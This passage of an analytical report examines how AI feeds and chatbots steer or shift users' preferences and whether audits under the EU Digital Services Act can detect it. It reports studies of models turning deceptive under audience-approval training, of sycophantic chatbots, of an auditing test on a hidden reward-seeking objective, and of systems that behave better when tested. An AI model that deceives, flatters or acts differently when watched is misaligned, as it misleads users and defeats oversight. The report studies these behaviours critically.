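With both weights at 1 and a moving cost $c$ of 0.5, $x$ is 0.5, and the owner can choose the direction. If $c$ were 0, any visible slant the user disliked would drive her away.

A chatbot user may not see the slant, though. The newspapers in the model announce their slant in advance, and anyone can buy a copy and check it. A chatbot answers in private, and its maker may not reveal its instructions. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, few shoppers noticed the bias of chatbots that concealed what they were promoting. A rival could question the chatbot and publish the answers, but it would not see what the chatbot tells a particular user after months of conversation.

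Personalisation also weakens the protection a reader gets from comparing two sources. Comparing two newspapers helps her correct for their slant because they serve different readers, but two personalised chatbots both slant their answers towards her beliefs. If she believes 1 and the facts are 0, each chatbot tells her 0.5 and leaves out the same bad news, so she learns nothing by comparing them. A second chatbot may still reveal a slant that an operator has imposed for reasons other than matching her beliefs.

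Free services may be less bad than newspapers in one respect. The papers became more extreme than their readers so they could charge more. A free service does not have that motive, though it still has an interest in holding people's attention.

### Competing for attention

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model companies that earn money from the time people spend. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once someone has joined, each further minute on it is more tempting. If she gives attention $a_k$ to platform $k$, whose addictiveness is $d_k$, she gets

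$$\sum_k u(a_k, d_k) - C\Big(\sum_k a_k\Big)$$

where $u$ is the benefit from each platform and $C$ the cost of the attention she gives up. She cannot spend more than $A$ in total.

Competition gives companies reasons to make their platforms both less and more addictive. A user with several platforms can easily drop one, so each company has a reason to make its own less addictive. But each company also wants the time she spends on the other platforms, and addictive features win that time. Which effect is stronger depends on how much attention she has to give.

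Ichihashi and Kim illustrate the model with $u = 1 - e^{-(a-d)}$ and a cost of 0.5 for each unit of attention. Solving that version for two values of $A$ gives these figures:

| Attention available | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's benefit, one platform | User's benefit, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

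When a user has little attention to give, a single platform gets all of it anyway and gains nothing from being addictive. Two platforms compete over how she divides it, and she ends up worse off. When she has more attention to give, a single platform uses addictive features to take as much as it can until she barely benefits from joining, and a rival makes her better off. People who already fill their spare hours with apps are probably closer to the first case, so another app would make things worse for them.

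This is also an argument for time limits. If a rule cut the attention available from 1.0 to 0.6, both platforms in the two-platform market would become less addictive, and the user's benefit would rise from 0.07 to 0.11. California's default time limits for children who use companion chatbots might work this way.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that charge a price that doesn't depend on use have no reason to be addictive, so they choose zero addictiveness. Users may still be better off with services that compete for attention, because being able to spend time on other platforms puts them in a stronger position. A chatbot subscription differs somewhat from the price in the model. A subscriber who has grown attached to a chatbot renews each month, so its maker can profit from dependence even if it doesn't profit from time spent using it.

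If addictive features cost money to build, companies may earn more by agreeing to cap them. If only one company made its service less addictive, it would lose users' attention to its competitors, which is a reason to set the cap by law or through an industry agreement.

In the model, users know how addictive each service is before they join, so they can foresee the temptation and stay away. A company whose system learned to change tastes may not know how addictive its service is, and in that case its users can't know either. When users can't foresee the harm, a rival can't attract them by being less addictive, but companies still compete for their time.

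### Tuning models to win customers

To win customers, a company can now train a language model directly on what its audience prefers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this kind of training affects a model's honesty. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated audience had thought of each version.

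Nobody rewarded lying, and the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked whether the messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation. The table shows the results of text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model's message beat the original model's in 55% of comparisons.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
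|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the other two, Llama's disinformation on social media fell even though its posts became more popular, so a model can sometimes gain popularity without becoming less honest.

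The paper's summary makes the tradeoff look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. The increases are also relative, and even after training, 97% or more of the sales pitches contained no misrepresentation. Still, disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a large increase by any measure.

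El and Zou tested one of the gains on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience was a fair guide to what sells, at least in that case. But these people never received the products, so they could not discover that a description was false and stop buying. The newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model were less biased because readers eventually found out whether the reporting was accurate.

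The experiment also involves less competition than its framing suggests. Two versions of the same model competed with each other, and no rival firm could point out a lie. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' choices would get the same result. The study gives good evidence that training on an audience's approval can make a model less honest without anyone intending it. Competition may push companies to train this way and punish those that refuse, but the experiment did not test that.

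### Do users want to be flattered?

Competition may give companies a reason to build flattering chatbots, because users seem to like them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again than people who used a less flattering one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

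Judging by their quality ratings, these participants seem to have mistaken flattery for good advice. Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument suggests that a rival could then help by exposing the flattery, whereas it would gain nothing by doing so if people liked flattery only as entertainment. But a rival's advertisement would probably do no better than the warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, which lowered trust in a flattering chatbot without clearly reducing its influence.

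Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, gave firm moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote whole personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The potential for disempowerment rose over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations where it was greater.

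Even at a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure) could have up to 100,000 severe cases daily. The ratings are more worrying for competition, because a company that trained its chatbot to avoid these conversations might see its approval scores fall while a competitor's rose. However, the link between these conversations and higher ratings is only a correlation. People in distress may be more grateful for any answer, and users may later regret sending a message they rated highly.

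The best-known case of users defending a flattering model began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested online, and some described the old model as a friend or confidant. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It soon made GPT-5 warmer too, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, despite further protests, and said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

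Customers demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI removed it, which seems to show competition making things worse, but its flattery was not the only issue. OpenAI had given users no time to adjust, GPT-5 had technical problems at launch, subscribers disliked the new usage limits, and some people missed GPT-4o's creative writing. The 0.1% figure doesn't prove that few people liked GPT-4o, because GPT-5 was by then the default and most users never change a default. The episode does show that a company can survive removing a model that some customers love if it can afford to lose them, which a small company selling only companionship could not.

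### Letting someone else do the ranking

Competition might work better if people could change who ranks their feed without leaving their friends. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that independent companies filter and rank what people see on the large platforms, a layer the group called middleware. The platform would still store the posts and connect people, but users could choose a ranking from a newspaper, church, university or company that they pay. A related proposal, interoperability, would require networks to exchange messages, so that someone who moved to a small network could still reach friends on a large one. On the social network Bluesky, users can already choose feeds that other people have built.

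This would help most against deliberate steering. In the switching formula above, $c$ would fall close to zero, so an owner who slanted the ranking against a user's wishes would soon lose the right to rank for her. An owner who wanted to steer users would also have to control many rankings instead of one. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues built for X shows that the technical part is feasible.

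It is less clear that middleware would reduce drift. A ranking company that charges a monthly fee has less reason to maximise viewing time than one that sells advertising. But if a language model checked 500 posts a day at a hypothetical 0.02 cents each, ranking would cost about $3 a month per user, before staff and profit. Many people would prefer a free service funded by advertising, which would also have a reason to maximise viewing time.

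Critics also worry that people will choose rankings that favor what they already believe. In that case middleware would reproduce the market that Mullainathan and Shleifer describe, with each provider serving one set of beliefs and perhaps exaggerating them. A political movement could offer its own ranking and steer everyone who signed up, though those users would know who ran it. Middleware also raises a privacy problem, because a provider can't rank a friend's private posts without reading them, and the friend has not agreed to that.

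Most people would probably keep the default ranking, as ChatGPT users mostly keep the default model. Anyone who wanted middleware to protect users would have to make them choose a ranking at sign-up or set a better default, and a better default again raises the question of who should choose it.

Chatbots have fewer parts to separate, because the same model finds the facts, selects them and writes the answer. A second company's model could check each answer for flattery or missing arguments before the user sees it. That might catch a bad answer about medication, but the checker can't restore facts it doesn't know, and users who enjoy praise would switch it off. A right to move one's chat history to another company would make leaving easier, but the history might carry the drift with it. If it shows that the woman with the video feed loves clips of people arguing, her new service will start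 by showing her more of them.

Middleware, which lets people pick the company that ranks their content, looks like good protection against a platform owner who slants the rankings. It is unproven against preference drift, because no long experiment seems to have tested whether people who use it end up closer to the preferences they would have developed otherwise.

### If AI changes what people ask for

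All these forms of competition rely on people leaving or complaining when a service gets worse for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) questions whether that will continue to work. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the systems that run society, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile machine. Markets, governments and culture serve people partly because people can buy elsewhere and vote, and partly because those systems need human work. As AI takes over that work and more of the decisions, the systems depend less on what people want. Changes in one system also affect the others, since companies with economic power can shape culture, and culture shapes how people vote and spend.

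If AI systems also shape preferences, the signals that are supposed to correct those systems weaken. In the click example, the user at first prefers A to B by 0.10, so a rival feed that offers only A could win her over. Once her current feed has raised her preference for B to 0.90, the rival looks worse to her by 0.30. She stays, and the rival that would have served her original taste loses money. The market favours the company that changed her preferences, even if neither company knows this has happened. Complaints don't correct the feed either, because she now likes what it shows her.

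Competition can also worsen the problem by pressuring companies to train on users' approval. A company that refuses may lose users to those that don't, and the people who would have to object are among those whose preferences are being changed. *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that preventing this would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation, much more research and ways to strengthen people's influence.

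Economists had a version of this dispute before modern AI. In 1958 John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, so satisfying them proves little about whether people are better off. Friedrich Hayek replied that people learn nearly all their wants beyond food and shelter from others, including their love of music and literature, and that learned wants are not worthless for that reason. He added that no single producer decides what people want, because each is only one influence among many.

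Hayek's reply is a strong answer to the claim that a preference is fake if it was influenced. But his point about many influences depends on those influences being independent. It fits a world with hundreds of publishers and friends who disagree better than one in which most people get their news, entertainment and advice from a few AI systems that all learned from users' approval. Mullainathan and Shleifer's result also suggests this, since differences between newspapers helped their readers more than the number of newspapers did.

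Others doubt the scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual AI catastrophe, points out that these accounts assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. That assumption is especially doubtful for preferences, because people often notice that something is wrong while it is happening. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 even though they were the ones being flattered. Severe cases were also rare in Sharma and colleagues' data, although the potential for them was growing. However, users noticed the change in GPT-4o because it was abrupt, whereas the scenario involves gradual change.

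Less competition would not obviously be better either. Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that replacing competitive news with state-run or heavily regulated news is risky, because governments most want to control information when it matters most. A single AI provider, public or private, would have less reason to chase clicks but a much better chance of steering everyone.

The argument from gradual disempowerment also overlooks that people other than the user can object, as they did in many of the chatbot cases that have reached court. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and so did a woman who says that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions. They saw a change that the user did not see or did not mind. Relatives and friends can keep noticing such changes as long as they don't take their own view of what is normal from the same system.

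## Can audits detect both causes?

Relatives may notice when one person changes sharply, but they are unlikely to notice a small change across millions of people or to know whether a company caused it. An audit, a structured check by someone other than the team that built the system, could in principle do both. An auditor can inspect the operator's instructions, the system's outputs, its training objectives or its effects on users. What the auditor can learn about steering and drift depends on which of these they see.

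### What an auditor can inspect

Deliberate steering is easiest to find when somebody has written it down. An auditor with access to xAI's change log and running system would have found both the February edit to Grok and the instructions that its code added in July. A log of changes to a feed would show any boost the company gave certain videos, and when the boost started and ended, as in the bedtime campaign.

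Auditors can learn much less about drift from logs. A company's feed might have moved a woman from documentaries to arguments even though no one there had edited the code in two years, because the system retrained itself on her clicks.

External tests of a chatbot's outputs can reveal a slant whatever its cause. The New York Times tested Grok this way with 41 political questions. Such tests are easy to repeat because testers can question a chatbot as often as they like. To detect a rise in slanted answers from 10% to 15%, with the error rates researchers usually accept, a tester needs about 690 answers from each version.

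To test a feed with simulated users, testers can open two accounts with the same stated age and country, let one linger on sad videos while the other scrolls past them, and compare what each sees next. Amnesty International has run tests of this sort on TikTok. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that in some cases a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in under an hour.

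A simulated user has no tastes, however, so a test like this shows what a feed offers but not how it changes people. The tester also has to decide which users to simulate. In the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a model flattered only the 2% of users who were vulnerable. If a tester draws 100 simulated people at random from such a population, the chance that none is vulnerable is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. With 20 people it is 67%.

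Auditors can find an incentive for preference drift in training objectives and launch metrics before anyone's preferences change. An auditor at OpenAI in April 2025 would have seen that the company had added a thumbs-up signal without a test for sycophancy. But an incentive doesn't prove that drift or manipulation has occurred, and Carroll and colleagues point out that even people with full access to a model have no broadly accepted way to demonstrate manipulation.

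Objectives can also be hidden in the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even where this made its answers worse. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data and found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The result is encouraging for audits with access to weights and training data, but the researchers had planted this objective, and one that emerged by accident might be vaguer.

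An auditor who looks only at the current objective could miss that the operator tried several engagement metrics and kept the one that moved users in the direction it wanted. The evidence would be in the records of the rejected versions and in what managers knew about each.

Studies of effects on users come closest to measuring preference change. The experiment on X is the best example, though it could not show whether anyone at the company intended the shift in opinions it found.

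| What the auditor inspects | Deliberate steering | Preference drift |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and change logs | Yes, if someone wrote it down | Rarely |
| Outputs, tested from outside | Yes, without showing the motive | Only what the system offers |
| Objectives and launch metrics | Sometimes | The incentive, not the change |
| Effects on users | Yes, without showing the motive | Yes, if the study is large and long enough |

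### How many people does it take?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a feed has shifted its users' preferences by $\delta$ standard deviations. The auditor randomly assigns half the participants to the feed and half to something else, then compares the averages. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, $n$ is about 6,300. The X experiment found shifts roughly twice that size, which take about a quarter as many people to detect.

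Real audits would be harder. The table works out some complications from the same formula.

| Situation | People per group |
|---|---|
| A shift of 0.05, one outcome | 6,300 |
| The same shift, but the auditor tests 20 outcomes and guards against false alarms | 12,000 |
| The same shift, but half of one group drifts back to the other feed | 25,000 |
| A shift of 0.5 in 2% of users and none in the rest | 157,000 |

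The last row matters most if harm falls on a few people. An average across all users hides that harm, so an auditor would do better to identify vulnerable users beforehand and study them separately.

An auditor needs only about half as many people if participants answer the same questions before the study and their earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones. A longer study can also help. If a shift of 0.05 after a month grew to 0.20 after a year, about 390 people per group would be enough to find it, although many would drop out along the way. But the formula is optimistic. The 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources had nearly 12,000 people in each group and could still rule out only shifts of 0.12 or more, probably in part because weighting a sample to resemble all users reduces precision.

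For a company with 100 million users, these numbers are small. It could keep 0.1% of them on a different feed and compare those 100,000 people with the rest. Asking them what they value would cost more than recording clicks, but not much for such a company. The main difficulty is that outsiders have to recruit their own participants before they can assign anyone to a feed.

The auditor also can't simply use people who have already avoided the system as a control group, because they presumably differ from everyone else. For example, large platforms in the EU must offer a feed without profiling. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) cites an anonymous European official, via Politico, as saying that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. Out of 10 million users that would be 20,000, enough for the formula, but people who look for that setting may already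 distrust the ordinary feed. For a chatbot that most of a country uses, there may be no comparable group of non-users at all, which would leave the auditor without a baseline again.

Asking people whether a system has changed them is no substitute for an audit. Carroll and colleagues warn that the question itself may lead people to say yes.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act is the law that goes furthest towards requiring such checks. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines. Article 34, reproduced in FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design, functioning or use of their services, including harm to democratic debate, to minors and to people's well-being. They must do this every year and before launching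 any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

Motive makes little difference to this duty. The text in Prighter's *Article 34* requires companies to consider how their recommender systems affect each risk. That would cover a ranking that an owner slanted on purpose as well as one that drifted. It also requires them to consider "intentional manipulation of their service", but its examples, inauthentic use and automated exploitation, suggest that legislators were thinking more of bots and outside campaigns than of owners.

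Article 35 then requires companies to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether they have met these and their other duties under the same chapter of the Act. According to Prighter, the company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

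Another route is Article 40, which lets the regulator require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers can also ask a company directly for public data, such as a library of posts, or go through a vetting process to obtain data that is not public. Records of a company's own A/B tests would be especially useful because the company has already assigned its users to different feeds, so researchers would not need to recruit 12,600 people. However, those tests usually measure clicks rather than what people value.

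Most of these duties will apply to ChatGPT, whether the Commission has listed it as a platform or a search engine. They begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, according to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, so for a service listed on 31 August 2026 they should begin around the end of the year. OpenAI would then have to assess the risks of ChatGPT's design, and flattery is an obvious one to consider.

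### What the first audits said about recommenders

The companies published their first audits in late 2024. None of the recommender checks that researchers have described assessed whether a feed had changed anyone's preferences. The auditors mainly asked whether users could find and change the settings, and what else they checked varied by firm.

YouTube's auditor, the accounting firm EY, compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an effect. EY also audited Facebook and Instagram, where it checked that users could find an option easily and select it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) points out that EY's reports on these two services were nearly identical. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not obtain enough evidence that the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period. According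 to *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025), Pinterest's auditor read documentation and code, and X's auditor abandoned its planned testing for lack of resources.

The auditors seem to have followed habits from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. The same can't be assumed of a recommender that retrains continuously. In Solarova and colleagues' comparison, KPMG admitted uncertainty and reached a negative conclusion, while YouTube's auditor reached a positive one without publishing any measure of how much the settings mattered. The comparison covers only the public versions of the audit reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better evidence.

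Platforms' explanations can also mislead auditors. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts by saying "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented on anything.

Opinions on risk assessments were even more generous. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all nineteen reports and found that auditors mostly confirmed that the right documents and procedures existed. Only X received negative opinions on its handling of systemic risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found gaps in how X had assessed its recommender and criticised its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI thought X should also have considered whether it created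 risks. FTI examined this deliberate choice without having to ask about X's motive.

Negative audit opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second years, according to figures from KPMG, itself one of the auditors, in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Companies may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient, and the figures can't separate the two.

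### TikTok's feed

The Commission has gone further than the auditors. It opened a formal case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, and on 6 February 2026 it preliminarily found that the app's addictive design broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also thought that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

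This finding did not depend on what anyone at TikTok intended. The Commission analysed the company's risk reports, internal data and documents, reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction. This method resembles a combined audit of objectives and effects, except that the Commission could demand answers from the company.

A second finding, on 6 November 2026, concerned drift more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the algorithm gave viewing time more weight than a user's explicit request to see less of something,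 so the "not interested" button might not change the feed. The Commission also found that TikTok's measures to diversify content did not reduce the repetition enough.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly. It could demand this change of objective because it had learned how the system weighed its signals. Tests with simulated users might have shown that the button did little, but could hardly have shown why.

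TikTok rejects both findings. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the first "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok says the second is based on inaccurate claims about how its platform works. Both findings are preliminary. TikTok can respond and offer changes, and the Commission had not fined it as of 24 November 2026, according to Infobae. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine near $11 billion.

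The case is a limited model for catching drift. It relies on harm to mental health, so the Commission can act without deciding what users ought to want. The Commission would probably not investigate a feed that moved a woman from documentaries to arguments but left her cheerful. The investigation has also lasted longer than the two years in which her tastes changed.

### Promises by chatbot makers

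Outside the EU's list, the audit commitments of 2026 are mostly voluntary and have other aims. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own rules, so the auditor would look at flattery or political slant only if the company had a rule about them.

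Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The idea came from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that was mainly about the pace of AI development rather than influence on users. Evaluators inside a laboratory could read reward signals and launch decisions that outsiders never see. If their assignment included sycophancy and political slant, they would be better placed to find both causes than any tester without that access. But a company that wanted to steer its users could exclude those subjects.

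### When the company controls the evidence

Auditors can usually see only what the company lets them see. Carroll and colleagues observe that researchers can hardly monitor a live recommender without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the results might embarrass them. The Digital Services Act creates a legal right of access, but this has not been enough. X told its auditor that it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, then failed to produce the assessment. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken its duty to give researchers access to public data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers that researchers still face.

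Outside testing is the best protection against this, since a company cannot refuse to show an auditor what it shows everyone. Solarova and colleagues propose adding simulated users to the official audits. They admit the choice of accounts and the length of sessions can change the result. An auditor should therefore publish these choices in advance and repeat the test with different ones.

A system may also behave better when someone is testing it. This can happen innocently if the company gives the auditor the wrong version. For example, an auditor who tested only the business version of Grok would have missed the slant of the version on X. A company could also recognise test accounts and make the system behave better for them, and some language models can tell a test from an ordinary conversation.

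Auditors can test a chatbot through ordinary accounts at unannounced times and compare the results with a sample of real conversations. If the chatbot flatters 2% of test users and 10% of real ones, either the test is flawed or the chatbot recognizes it and behaves differently. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude suggests that large-scale checks of real conversations are feasible. Users would have to trust the auditor with their privacy, which is a serious drawback because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages.

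### Auditors who depend on the audited

The company chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits any one auditor to ten consecutive years, but it does not stop a company from replacing an auditor it dislikes. After a critical report from FTI, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO for the second round.

BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no opinion on any duty the Commission is already investigating. BDO followed this advice. Four other services, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, had received no opinion on systemic risk in the first round for the same reason. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability, and notes that they withhold an opinion where an additional check is most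 needed. TikTok's first audit, for example, gave no opinion on the duties under which the Commission later found fault with its feed.

Scholars have proposed rotating audit firms or funding independent auditors with public money. Rotation alone would not have helped with X, because it would also remove critical auditors like FTI. It would be better for the regulator to assign the auditor and recover the cost from the company, so that auditors could not lose a client by writing a harsh report. This works less well when the government itself wants to steer people, which is one reason for independent researchers and journalists to keep testing as well.

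### Findings without consequences

Under Article 37, a company that receives anything short of a positive audit opinion must respond within a month, but it can decline the auditor's recommendations if it explains why. X did this and cited the Commission's own investigation as one of its reasons, using one form of oversight as an excuse not to follow the recommendations of another.

This arrangement can be defended because the audit is only evidence, and the duty to reduce risks comes from Article 35, which the Commission can enforce with fines. An auditor who could order changes to a feed would also have great power over what people see. But enforcement is slow. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, two years after opening its investigation, and had not yet reached a decision on X's systemic risks. The board of national regulators that advises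 the Commission has published a report on these risks but declined to assess whether platforms comply, according to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026).

Dittmer proposes shifting the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show with specific evidence that they meet binding design standards set by regulators. For drift, such a standard might require a company to keep a randomly chosen group of users on a different feed, survey that group and a group on the usual feed every year, and give the regulator the results. The company would then have to explain any large difference, even one that nobody there had wanted. This would cost a small company far more per user than TikTok, because a small service would have to survey just as many people.

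Deliberate steering raises a different problem. An auditor can prove it, but the operator may still be legally free to continue, as xAI probably was despite the EU's ban on manipulation. Publishing the audit would then help only if it embarrassed the operator. That was unlikely with xAI in July 2025, because its instructions to Grok were already public and Musk had announced what he wanted.
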